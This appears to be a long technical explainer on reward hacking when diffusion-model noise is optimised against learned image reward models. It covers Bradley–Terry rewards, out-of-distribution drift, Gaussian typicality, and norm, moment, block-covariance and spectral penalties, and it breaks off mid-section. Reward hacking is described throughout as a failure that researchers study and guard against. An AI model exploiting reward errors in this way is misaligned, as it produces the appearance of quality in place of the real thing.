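# Keeping optimised inputs on the training distribution so that they do not exploit reward models

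## Why does optimising an input against a reward model go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's outputs in place of human judges, who would be too expensive to consult every time. Developers of image generators use these scores to choose among finished pictures, to train a generator further, and to adjust the random noise from which a generator makes a picture. Each use pushes the output towards a higher score, and at first the pictures improve too. Often, though, they then stop improving while the score keeps rising, which is called reward hacking. One family of remedies keeps the optimised input statistically close to the models' training data, to avoid regions where the score is no longer meaningful.

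### Where a reward score comes from

Image reward models start from comparisons. A person looks at two images made from the same text prompt and picks one, and developers gather many thousands of such choices, sometimes millions. The network then learns a number r(x, c) for an image x and a prompt c, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The standard form is the Bradley–Terry model, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as

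P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | c) = σ(r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people really made.

Training on human comparisons constrains a reward model's score only for images like those people compared. For any other image, the score is an extrapolation. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, tested older reward models on two collections of human choices, one dominated by older image generators and one that adds photographs and newer generators. From the first collection to the second, the accuracy of PickScore, a widely used reward model, fell from 79.8% to 65.6%, and that of its rival HPSv2 fell from 83.3% to 65.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the fall must come from the second collection being harder, because their own HPSv3,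 trained on that kind of data, also dropped, from 85.4% to 76.9%. But the older models lost about six to ten points more than HPSv3 did, and these were ordinary pictures that nobody had optimised against the score.

Errors in a reward model cause harm only when they line up with what the optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the top scorer loses nothing. But a search for high scores also selects for overrated outputs, since an image can reach the top either by being good or by being misjudged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on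 the outputs of the system optimised against it. To detect the problem, researchers often use a held-out reward, a second score that isn't used in the optimisation. If the first score rises but the second doesn't, the gain is probably spurious.

More data helps but hasn't solved the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million human votes, then fine-tuned FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image generator, using only that model's score. The score kept rising, but real quality soon levelled off and then fell. Even the best checkpoint beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons according to one AI judge, and 41.7% according to another.

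### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Diffusion models generate images by reversing a process of corruption. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the forward half as a gradual conversion of data into noise, and the learned half as a route back through the same intermediate stages. In training, one takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, a vector whose entries are independent draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

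xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε.

As t grows, the weight αₜ on the image shrinks and the weight σₜ on the noise increases, until almost nothing but noise remains at the last step T. A network learns to estimate the noise in this mixture. To generate a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise x_T and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network estimates, until an image remains. The network also takes a text prompt as input at every step.

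The sampling steps can follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which makes each stage a fixed function of the one before it. The same noise and prompt then always produce the same image. For a fixed prompt, the whole sampler is therefore a function M that maps a noise vector z to an image M(z), and all variation in its output comes from z.

Other samplers follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh random noise zₜ at every step. The same starting noise x_T then gives a different result each time, which *B-DENSE* (2026) uses to motivate the deterministic version. In theory, the deterministic and stochastic samplers draw from the same distribution of images, as *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the input includes the noise added at every step, so that z = (x_T, z₁, …, z_T), it determines the stochastic sampler's output too.

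For a d-dimensional image, the deterministic sampler takes d noise values and the stochastic sampler takes roughly T times as many, where T is the number of steps, so a 50-step run has about fifty times as many values to adjust. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that the best reward reachable with the larger set can't be lower, because one particular choice of the added noise reproduces the deterministic sampler exactly. In their experiments the reward also climbed faster. However, adjusting more values also creates many more ways for the noise to stop looking random.

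### Choosing the noise instead of drawing it

Once M is a function, one can search over its input. Noise optimisation means solving

maximise r(M(z)) over z,

with the generator's weights fixed. (The prompt is fixed too, so it drops out of the notation.) One draws an ordinary z, generates the image, scores it, and computes by backpropagation how a small change in each entry of z would change the score. Then one moves the noise a little way uphill,

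z ← z + ℓ∇r(M(z)),

where ℓ is the step size and ∇ the gradient with respect to z, and starts over. Tang and colleagues call their version Direct Noise Optimization, or DNO. Eyring and colleagues apply the idea to generators that produce an image in a single step, which brings the time per image down to 20–50 seconds, against 10 to 40 minutes for the earlier methods they compare. If a reward has no usable gradient (the size of a JPEG file, say), one can estimate the gradient from repeated scoring.

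Tang and colleagues also prove that, for a smooth enough reward and a small enough step, the expected reward never falls from one step to the next. But the theorem covers only the reward, and the update rule has no term that measures whether z still resembles a random draw or M(z) a picture that the generator would ordinarily make.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights θ to raise the average of the same score, r(M_θ(z)), over random z. Most of the computation happens during training, which Tang and colleagues report takes about 12 and 56 hours of GPU time for two well-known methods, AlignProp and DDPO. After that, each image takes little compute, but a new reward requires more training. Noise optimisation takes minutes per image and leaves the generator unchanged.

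Best-of-n is cruder than either. It draws n ordinary samples, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients or training, but *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an unguided search that becomes very inefficient when high-reward images are rare among the generator's samples. Tang and colleagues ran it for ten minutes per image on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open generator, using the Aesthetic Score, a learned measure of attractiveness, as the reward. The average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. DNO reached 7.20 in three minutes, even with a penalty to keep the noise looking Gaussian.

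Best-of-n chooses only among ordinary samples, which limits it but also protects it. If one draw in a million gives a broken image, the best of 100 will be broken at most once in ten thousand tries, however much the reward model overrates broken images. Gradient ascent has no such bound, and can reach a noise vector that random sampling would effectively never produce.

### Shortcuts, and leaving the distribution

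Tang and colleagues separate two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward has a shortcut, so optimised samples score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from the generator's usual output. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimised samples fall outside what the generator would produce.

Reward models can learn many shortcuts. Su and colleagues tested whether reward models could match a picture to the right description of where its objects stand, and HPSv2 was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. They attribute this to the training data. When two images differ in style and polish as well as in content, a network can predict most votes from looks alone. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of images in which one had visible defects and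 the other had none. The original HPS family's score favoured the clean image in 108 pairs and the defective one in 94. ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards they tested, chose correctly 68% of the time, counting ties as half.

A reward model's biases on ordinary images don't reliably predict what optimising against it will produce. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which studies filling in missing parts of pictures, found that PickScore favours dim light, sparse composition and muted colours. Yet when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds of refinement, they got excessive colour saturation. The set-ups differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to expect anyone to be able to list a reward model's biases in advance and correct for them.

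For the second kind of failure Tang and colleagues built a demonstration small enough to draw. They trained a toy diffusion model to produce points spread evenly over a ring in the plane, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. Then they optimised the noise for the reward

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)²,

which peaks at the point (1.4, 1.4). That point lies about 1.98 from the centre, well outside the ring. The best that any point on the ring can do is to sit on the outer edge in the right direction, near (0.85, 0.85), for a reward of about −0.61. A search that respected the training distribution would pile its samples up there. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

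A model trained only on the ring can produce points off it because the network is only an approximation. Suppose instead that M were continuous and turned Gaussian noise into exactly the ring distribution. If some noise vector landed outside the ring, all the vectors close enough to it would too, and together they would make up a positive share of the samples, which contradicts the assumption. The trained network is accurate where training noise was plentiful and inaccurate where it was scarce, and gradient ascent tends to move into the inaccurate regions if the reward is higher there.

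The second demonstration used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, measured as the average of all the image's pixel values. The desired result was a black duck in a brighter scene, but after 50 steps the duck was white. By around step 20 it already looked more blue than black, and the probability that Tang and colleagues assigned to such noise under a Gaussian had dropped almost to zero.

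A picture of a white duck is normal. It is off-distribution only relative to the prompt, so it would pass a check on whether the image looks natural.

### Two models to push off their training data

In both demonstrations the reward is an exact formula, so no network had to learn what brightness is, and the white duck really is brighter than the black one. The failure therefore comes from the generator, which received a kind of noise it rarely saw in training. Tang and colleagues confirmed this without using a reward. They fed Stable Diffusion a vector of zeros, and the resulting image had nothing discernible in it. They also drew a quarter of a noise vector at random and repeated it four times. Each entry looked normal by itself, but the whole vector had an obvious pattern, and the image was again poor.

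A learned reward is a second network that optimisation can mislead. Zhai and colleagues argue that optimising the noise drives the generator to make images it normally would not, and that the reward model's scores become unreliable on these images because its training covered only normal ones. Their example is weaker than their argument. They asked for a picture of a fly and optimised the noise for the Aesthetic Score, and DNO returned a high-scoring image with no fly in it. But the Aesthetic Score doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so it may have correctly rated the image as an attractive picture of something else. The fall in accuracy that Ma and colleagues measured on newer images is better evidence that reward models degrade away from their training data, though those images were ordinary, not optimised.

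The two failures can reinforce each other. The gradient passes through both the reward model and the generator, so optimisation can move the noise towards errors in either model that raise the score. Unusual noise produces an unusual image, the reward model scores that image unreliably, and the next step follows the gradient of that score. This doesn't always happen. When Tang and colleagues optimised "black duck" for the Aesthetic Score, the noise stayed much closer to Gaussian than it had under the brightness reward, which they attributed to the Aesthetic Score penalising malformed images. A learned reward can therefore partly limit the drift, as long as the images stay within the range it can score reliably.

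### Staying close to the training distribution

People who fine-tune generators already have a standard precaution. They subtract from the reward a penalty on how far the new distribution of images has moved from the old one, and they measure the distance by KL divergence. To get the KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q, draw samples from p, work out for each how many times likelier it is under p than under q, take the logarithm, and average:

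KL(p‖q) = average over x drawn from p of log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as p puts weight on things that q almost never produces. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus λ·KL(p‖p_θ), where p_θ is the original generator's distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ring example, any p that placed a share of its points outside the ring would incur an infinite penalty. The penalty is less effective against shortcuts. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty at similar reward levels and found much the same hacking in both, although the penalised runs took longer to reach those levels.

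Noise optimisation needs a slightly different remedy, because it yields a single vector, which has no distribution to compare. It has an advantage over fine-tuning, though, because the noise distribution is known to be the standard Gaussian by construction, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of natural images. We can therefore maximise r(M(z)) only over noise that could pass for an ordinary Gaussian draw, either by subtracting a penalty that grows as z becomes less typical of such a draw or by confining z to a suitable set. Eyring and colleagues argue that if the generator is well calibrated and its weights are frozen, noise that stays near its usual distribution should not lead to hacked images. Such noise should produce ordinary pictures, which the reward model learned to score, so one constraint on z would protect both networks from drift. It would not remove shortcuts that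 the reward model already uses on ordinary pictures. The constraint also can't simply favour the most probable noise, because the Gaussian density is highest at the vector of zeros, which produced an empty image.

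## What does typical random noise look like?

According to *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025), the image generator FLUX starts from a noise vector with 65,536 entries. Each entry is more likely to fall near zero than near any other value, so the density is highest at the vector of zeros. But random sampling never produces anything like that vector, so the generator was never trained on it.

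A biased coin behaves the same way. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence. Real runs have about 600 heads, because only one sequence is all heads and an enormous number have roughly 600.

### Density, volume and the norm

For Gaussian noise, the counterpart of the number of heads is the norm, the length of the vector:

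‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_D²).

For a single standard Gaussian entry z, z² has mean 1 and z⁴ has mean 3, so z² has variance 3 − 1² = 2. The D entries of the full noise vector are independent, so their means and variances add, and the squared norm ‖z‖² has mean D and variance 2D. With D = 65,536, the squared norm is about 65,536, with a standard deviation of √131,072 ≈ 362.

The squared norm is close to D, so the norm is close to √D = 256. Near that point, a change of δ in the squared norm changes the norm by about δ/(2√D), so the norm's standard deviation is about √(2D)/(2√D) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which doesn't depend on D. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026), a method for steering the video models used to test robots, uses noise of about a million dimensions. That noise has a norm of about 1,000, and the norm's standard deviation is still about 0.71. More than 99.99% of draws lie within 3 of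 √D. Almost all Gaussian noise in high dimensions therefore lies in a thin shell of radius about √D.

The density of the noise is

p(z) = (2π)^(−D/2) · exp(−‖z‖²/2),

which is highest at zero. The log-density there exceeds that of an ordinary FLUX draw by ‖z‖²/2 ≈ 32,768 nats (units of the natural logarithm), a factor of about 10 to the power 14,231.

A draw near zero is still very unlikely, because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near zero. Moving from radius 256 to 128 raises the density by a factor of e^24,576, but halving the radius in 65,536 dimensions divides the volume by 2^65,536, or about e^45,426. A draw with norm 128 is therefore about e^20,850 times rarer than one with norm 256. In general, the probability of landing at radius r is proportional to r^(D−1) · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √(D−1).

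Information theory has a formal definition of the region where the samples fall. As Seo and colleagues write it for Gaussian noise, the typical set contains every z for which

|−(1/D) log p(z) − h| ≤ δ,

where h = ½ log(2πe) ≈ 1.42 is the entropy of one entry, meaning its average negative log-density, and δ is a small tolerance. Substituting the Gaussian density reduces the condition to |‖z‖²/D − 1| ≤ 2δ. So the formal typical set is just the shell, and membership depends only on the norm.

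### Why a likelihood penalty shrinks the noise

The obvious way to keep optimised noise ordinary is to add its log-density to the reward with some weight λ. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

r(M(z)) − (λ/2)‖z‖².

The gradient of the added term is −λz, which always points from z towards zero. With step size ℓ, each update multiplies every entry by 1 − ℓλ before adding the reward's contribution. If ℓλ = 0.01 and the reward is flat, 100 steps shrink a FLUX noise vector from norm 256 to about 94. A random draw would almost certainly never be that short, yet every step improves the penalty term.

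Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, in *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, reject this penalty for that reason. Seo and colleagues illustrate the damage with videos generated from noise that had high density but lay outside the typical set. People in the videos became blurry or turned into vehicles. A penalty based on the distribution of the norm, which peaks near 256, doesn't have this bias.

### Values, neighbours and frequencies

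Giving an input the correct norm fixes only the average of its squared entries. Genuine noise has many other regularities, and with 65,536 entries most of them are easy to measure.

If we ignore position and make a histogram of the entries, it should follow the bell curve. About 68% of the values should lie between −1 and 1, roughly 180 should be further than 3 from zero, and the largest should be a little over 4 in size. We can also check the moments, which are the averages of successive powers of z (z, z², z³, ...). For a standard Gaussian they are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 15 and so on, and Hwang and colleagues show that the full list of moments uniquely determines the distribution.

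Genuine noise also has no correlation between positions. If you multiply each entry by the one at any fixed offset, such as one place to the right, and average the products, the result should be within about 1/256 ≈ 0.004 of zero. A correlation of 0.05 between neighbours would be hard to see in a picture of the noise, but it is over twelve standard errors from zero.

A third way to describe the noise is by its frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites the noise as a sum of waves, from broad swells to pixel-by-pixel alternation, and the power spectrum gives the energy in each wave. The transform, suitably scaled, is a rotation of the vector. Since the Gaussian density depends only on the norm, rotation doesn't change the distribution, so every frequency has the same energy on average. Engineers call this white noise. A flat spectrum is equivalent to having no correlation between different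 pixels, because the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlations at all offsets.

The spectrum is flat only on average. In a single draw, the power at most frequencies follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. About 5% of frequencies have more than three times the average power, and almost 10% have less than a tenth of it, so the flatness appears only after averaging over many frequencies. Hwang and colleagues point out that maximising the likelihood of each frequency separately pushes them all to the same magnitude. That removes the natural variation and distorts the histogram of values. As with the zero vector, the mistake is to treat the peak of the density as a typical draw.

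Both the histogram and the spectrum of the noise affect image quality. When Hwang and colleagues gave FLUX the prompt "A car", the picture was visibly degraded if either the histogram or the spectrum was wrong. FLUX produced a clean, realistic car only when both were right.

### A checkerboard on the shell

An extreme example shows how little the norm constrains the entries. A 256 × 256 checkerboard with +1 on the black squares and −1 on the white ones has 65,536 entries. Their squares add up to 65,536, so the norm is exactly 256. The log-density per entry equals its expected value, which puts the checkerboard at the centre of the formal typical set. Yet it contains only two values, each entry is the negative of its neighbours, and all the energy is at one frequency.

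Checking the histogram catches this vector, but the vector is easy to alter so that it passes. If we draw Gaussian noise and replace its signs with those of the checkerboard, both the norm and the histogram are right, up to sampling error. The pattern is still there, though. Neighbouring entries have a correlation of −2/π ≈ −0.64, and one frequency has over 40,000 times the average power. Chang and colleagues similarly adjusted a checkerboard until its values looked Gaussian, and found that its spatial structure survived.

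Adding a check on correlation or on the spectrum would catch this version too, but not every kind of structure. Suppose the first half of a vector is genuine noise, and the second half repeats it with a fresh random sign on every entry. The histogram is right, no two positions are correlated, and the expected spectrum is flat. Comparing the squares of the entries would reveal the repetition at once, but someone would have to think of running that test.

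### One vector has no distribution

These examples are difficult because "Gaussian" describes a random process, not a single vector. Any particular vector has probability zero, and all vectors with the same norm have the same density. If we sort the values of a Gaussian draw from smallest to largest, we get a smooth ramp with the same density as the original. The ramp is suspicious only because so few arrangements are that orderly, and making this precise requires a definition of order.

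Chang and colleagues call this the "hard problem of Gaussianity". Ideally, one would measure the KL divergence between the Gaussian and the distribution P that the optimised vector came from. But P is unknown, and one sample isn't enough to reconstruct it.

The usual solution is to treat a single long vector as many short samples. If z is a genuine draw, its 65,536 entries are independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, enough to estimate a histogram very accurately. Chang and colleagues also collect pairs of adjacent entries and compare them with a two-dimensional Gaussian. Collecting entries in different ways tests for different kinds of structure.

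Failing a test like this makes a vector unlikely to be genuine noise, but passing doesn't prove that it is. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test for a normal histogram and an absence of correlation, which they describe as necessary conditions. A vector that passes both tests may still have some other structure, and they add that no single test can detect every form of dependence. Running more tests helps, but it also makes genuine noise more likely to fail at least one by chance. With 100 independent tests, each set to reject 1% of genuine draws, about 63% of genuine draws would fail at least one.

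Passing the tests is also weaker evidence that a noise vector is typical if the vector was optimised rather than drawn at random. Random noise that passes ten tests would probably pass an eleventh. An optimiser constrained by ten tests can still move the noise in any direction they don't measure, and will do so if that raises the reward.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) questions the choice of statistic. The origin looks very typical by density but very atypical by norm, and according to the paper there is no obvious reason to prefer the norm to other features. This is a fair objection for data in general, but there is a partial answer for diffusion models, because the network trained on noise from the thin shell and may behave badly elsewhere. A statistic is worth constraining if changing it makes the output worse. Hwang and colleagues tested this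 experimentally for the histogram and the spectrum.

### Likelihood and typicality in trained density models

Researchers trying to detect unfamiliar images found the gap between density and typicality independently of noise optimisation. They used density models, which are generative networks that can also compute the probability density of any image. An old proposal was to train such a model on ordinary data and reject any input it assigned a low density.

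Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means Glow gave the average house number about 2^3,300 times the density of the average CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, gave the same result. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the photographs a higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that images from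 outside the training distribution with inflated likelihoods tend to be simpler than the training images.

A year later, much the same team proposed typicality as the explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). They observed that sampling from the CIFAR-10 model never produces house numbers, despite their high density. In their view, house numbers, like the zero vector, lie in a region of high density and negligible volume. They therefore rejected batches of images whose average negative log-density was too far above or below the model's entropy. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms.

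The density-based test could miss foreign images when their densities overlapped with those of the training images. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. Another test mapped each image back to Glow's noise and checked only the norm of that noise. It flagged 9% of pairs of house-number images and 35% of batches of 25, far fewer than the density-based test, although it did better on another set of foreign images.

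Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the paradox occurs even without a neural network. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random image from another dataset is rated more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5. When the other dataset was house numbers, rejecting low likelihoods scored 0.02, meaning that it nearly always rated the CIFAR-10 image as more suspicious. Rejecting unusually high or low likelihoods scored 0.76. The best score, 0.95, came from removing the correlations that CIFAR-10 images normally have and checking whether any correlation remained. For this pair of datasets, then, the correlations contained the missing information, which the total density largely hides.

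The cause is still in dispute. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors argued in 2021 that the models had estimated the distribution badly. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) disagrees, because likelihoods also failed to separate foreign images from the models' own samples. It instead attributes the paradox to foreign images lying in regions of high density but very little probability mass. A further problem, according to Wang and colleagues, is that for a distribution as complicated as natural images, nobody has a typical set as well defined as the Gaussian shell. Noise optimisation avoids this problem because it works with Gaussian noise.

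Researchers still use typicality despite the dispute. *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to diffusion models and single images, and *LACToS* (2026) describes it as more effective than likelihood for judging whole images.

The comparison closest to noise optimisation comes from Bomatter and colleagues. Their generator is a continuous normalising flow, which works much like a deterministic diffusion sampler and can run backwards from an image to its noise. If the flow were perfect, images that it almost never generates would have to come from noise that almost never occurs, whatever their density. So they ran each image backwards and tested its noise for a Gaussian histogram and a suitably varied power spectrum. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC scores were:

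| Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality of the density | Tests on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images (average) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The tests on the noise did best in all three cases, though 0.671 on faces is a modest result. Their errors were typically to flag images with large areas of plain background, including ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The flow mapped these images to noise in which the flat patches were still visible, and Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network's architecture is the cause. So in a real generator, some ordinary pictures correspond to atypical noise, and a strict constraint on the noise would exclude those pictures.

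## How do penalty terms keep optimised noise typical?

A Gaussianity penalty is a function L(z) that is small for typical noise and grows as the noise departs from it. Noise optimisation then maximises

r(M(z)) − λL(z),

where the weight λ sets how much reward a given departure costs. Published penalties differ mainly in which regularities of Gaussian noise they measure. The simplest measure only the length of the vector, and the most elaborate compare neighbouring pixels at several scales.

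### Length and the first few moments

The likelihood penalty shrinks noise towards zero. The simplest fix comes from *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023). Noise for Stable Diffusion has 16,384 entries, so its norm is almost always close to 128. Samuel and colleagues rescaled noise vectors without changing their direction, and the images got worse when the norm was above or below 128. Blending two noise vectors works badly for the same reason, since the midpoint of two independent draws has a norm of only about 128/√2 ≈ 91.

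Samuel and colleagues therefore use the density of the norm in place of the density of the vector. The negative logarithm of the norm's density gives the penalty

L_norm(z) = ‖z‖²/2 − (D − 1) log‖z‖,

up to a constant. Its minimum lies at ‖z‖² = D − 1, almost exactly on the shell where genuine noise falls. Near the minimum, the penalty grows as the square of the distance from the shell, so a FLUX vector with norm 259 instead of 256 costs about 9.

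*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) adopted this penalty for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. The paper prints the formula with its sign reversed, so minimising it as printed would drive the norm away from the shell. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues had also considered penalising unlikely images instead of unlikely noise, but when they blanked out the middle of a photograph, their model gave the result a higher density than the original. ReNO (Eyring and colleagues) also uses the norm penalty, adding −L_norm to the rewards at every gradient step.

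The gradient of L_norm is a multiple of z, so the penalty can scale the noise up or down but can't change its pattern.

Another common penalty treats the entries of z as if they came from a Gaussian with their own mean μ and variance σ², and computes the KL divergence of that Gaussian from the standard one:

L_KL(z) = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

Chang and colleagues show how this penalty relates to the likelihood penalty. Both are KL divergences from the standard Gaussian, but they assume different distributions for z. If the distribution is a single point at z, the divergence is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant (formally an infinite one), which is smallest at z = 0. If the distribution has its own variance σ², the divergence includes the term −log σ², which grows as σ² shrinks, so the penalty no longer pulls z towards zero.

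A kurtosis penalty controls the tails of the histogram:

L_kurt(z) = (average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3)².

Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when extreme values are too common. A kurtosis penalty does not depend on scale, so multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the penalty unchanged.

Researchers still use penalties of this kind. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in missing parts of 3D objects, penalises errors in the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the optimised noise, each with its own weight. Without the penalty, the preserved part of the object still came out well, but the newly generated part became more distorted with each additional step. *InverFill* (2026), which fills in missing parts of images, penalises only errors in the mean and variance.

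None of these penalties depends on an entry's position. The gradient at each entry depends only on its value and on averages over the whole vector, so entries with equal values receive equal updates. If the steps are small enough, the ranking of the entries never changes. On a checkerboard, every black square starts with a higher value than every white one. That stays true however well the penalty corrects the histogram, and neighbouring squares end up with the correlation of −0.64 calculated earlier for noise with checkerboard signs.

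Neither penalty moves an exact board of +1s and −1s at all. Its mean and variance are already right, so the KL penalty is zero. Its kurtosis is 1 instead of 3, but 1 is the lowest possible kurtosis, so the gradient of the kurtosis penalty is zero there.

### Correlations within short blocks

To detect a pattern, a penalty has to compare entries with each other. In DNO, Tang and colleagues cut the noise into m blocks of k entries, z₁, …, z_m, so that D = mk. If the noise is genuine, the blocks are m independent draws from a k-dimensional Gaussian whose mean is zero and whose covariance matrix is the identity I. Two numbers measure the departure from this:

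M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

M₁ is the length of the average block. M₂ is the largest error in the covariance matrix in any direction. It grows when the variances are wrong or when positions within a block are correlated.

Genuine noise rarely gives large values of M₁ or M₂. Concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of random draws is likely to stray, put upper bounds on the probability of exceeding the observed values:

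p₁ = min{2 exp(−mM₁²/(2k)), 1}

p₂ = min{2 exp(−(m/2) · max(√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)²), 1}.

Tang and colleagues print "max" instead of the outer "min" in both formulas, which must be a slip. A probability can't exceed 1, and with "max" neither bound could fall below 1, so the penalty would never discourage anything. The penalty is −(log p₁ + log p₂), averaged over random shuffles of the entries. By default k is 2, and each optimisation step uses 100 shuffles.

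A FLUX vector has 32,768 blocks when k = 2. Raising every entry by 0.05 gives M₁ ≈ 0.07 and p₁ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the penalty controls the mean tightly. The covariance bound is looser. A correlation of 0.05 between the two positions in a block gives p₂ ≈ 0.019, although an exact calculation would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Correlations below about 0.029 are not penalised.

This looseness is an advantage because DNO's covariance term is zero for nearly all genuine noise and so does not alter it. The norm penalty keeps altering noise that was already typical, because it is lowest at one exact radius and genuine draws scatter around that radius.

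The choice of k matters more than the number of shuffles. Tang and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 100 while darkening pictures of white animals. With k = 1 there is no covariance between positions to measure, and the results were worse than with 2 or 10. Results were also poor with k = 100, because longer blocks leave fewer of them, which weakens the bounds. At k = 100, M₂ for a FLUX vector would have to exceed about 1.06 before p₂ fell below 1.

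### The average spectrum

Hwang and colleagues measure correlation over the whole vector at once. Their method, MPGR (Moment- and Power-Spectrum-based Gaussianity Regularization), starts with a penalty for each moment,

Lₙ(z) = | |average of zᵢⁿ|^(1/n) − μₙ^(1/n) |,

where μₙ is the nth moment of the standard Gaussian. They use only n = 1 and n = 2. L₁ is then the size of the mean, and L₂ is the gap between 1 and the root-mean-square entry. As D grows, L₂ has the same minimum as the norm penalty.

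The rest of MPGR works on the Fourier transform ẑ of the noise. For genuine noise, the real and imaginary parts of nearly every coefficient ẑ_j are independent Gaussians with variance D/2. The scaled magnitude s = |ẑ_j|/√D therefore has the density

f(s) = 2s · exp(−s²),

with a mean of √π/2 ≈ 0.886 and a standard deviation of about 0.46.

A penalty that summed −log f(s) over all frequencies would push every coefficient to the peak of f, at s = 1/√2, and remove the natural variation described earlier. It would also leave too little energy, because the squared magnitude would be ½ at every frequency when it should average 1. The norm of a FLUX vector would then fall from 256 to about 181.

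MPGR instead averages the magnitudes over random batches of 16 frequencies and penalises only the batch averages:

L_power(z) = average over batches B of |(1/16) Σ |ẑ_j|/√D − 0.875|,

where the sum runs over the frequencies j in B and 0.875 approximates the true mean. An average of 16 magnitudes has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so a typical batch is already near the target, while the frequencies within it can differ widely.

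Batching weakens the pressure towards a level spectrum but doesn't remove it, because random batches can all hit the target exactly only if every magnitude is 0.875. The term L₂ counteracts this pressure by requiring the squared magnitudes to average 1. With a mean of 0.875 and a mean square of 1, the magnitudes have a standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the natural spread of 0.46.

The complete penalty is L₁ + L₂ + 25·L_power. It has no term for skewness, kurtosis or any higher moment, because Hwang and colleagues found that the first two moments and the spectrum were enough in practice.

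The spectral term is closely related to DNO's covariance term. If the spectrum is flat on average, different positions are uncorrelated, so short blocks have a covariance close to the identity. Hwang and colleagues prove this for noise whose statistics are the same at every position in the vector. DNO with short blocks covers only correlations within each block, whereas MPGR covers correlations at every offset. MPGR also scales well, because a fast Fourier transform takes time proportional to D log D.

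### What random shuffling does to these tests

Both DNO and MPGR shuffle the entries of the noise vector before testing for correlation, because Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise after shuffling and should pass in any order. But shuffling also destroys the patterns that the tests are supposed to find.

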